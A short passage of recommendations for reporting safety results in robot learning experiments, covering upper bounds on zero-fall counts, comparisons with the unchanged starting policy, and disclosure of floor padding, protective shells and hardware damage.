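- An upper limit next to every count of zero, both per episode and per run. "No falls in 30 episodes" should come with "compatible with a rate of up to 9.5%, if the episodes are independent", and three clean runs with the corresponding 63%.
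- A comparison on the same robot under the same protection. The unchanged starting policy is the minimum, because it shows whether learning added any risk. If a rival method is too dangerous to finish, the researchers should report when and why they stopped it.
- The physical protection and any damage. Smith and colleagues covered their indoor floor with dense foam tiles, and a colleague printed a protective shell for the robot. A fall onto foam is a different event from a fall onto concrete, even if both count as one. The Open Ant's developers reported their robot's broken leg and the repair time, and such details let another laboratory judge whether it could afford the same failures.
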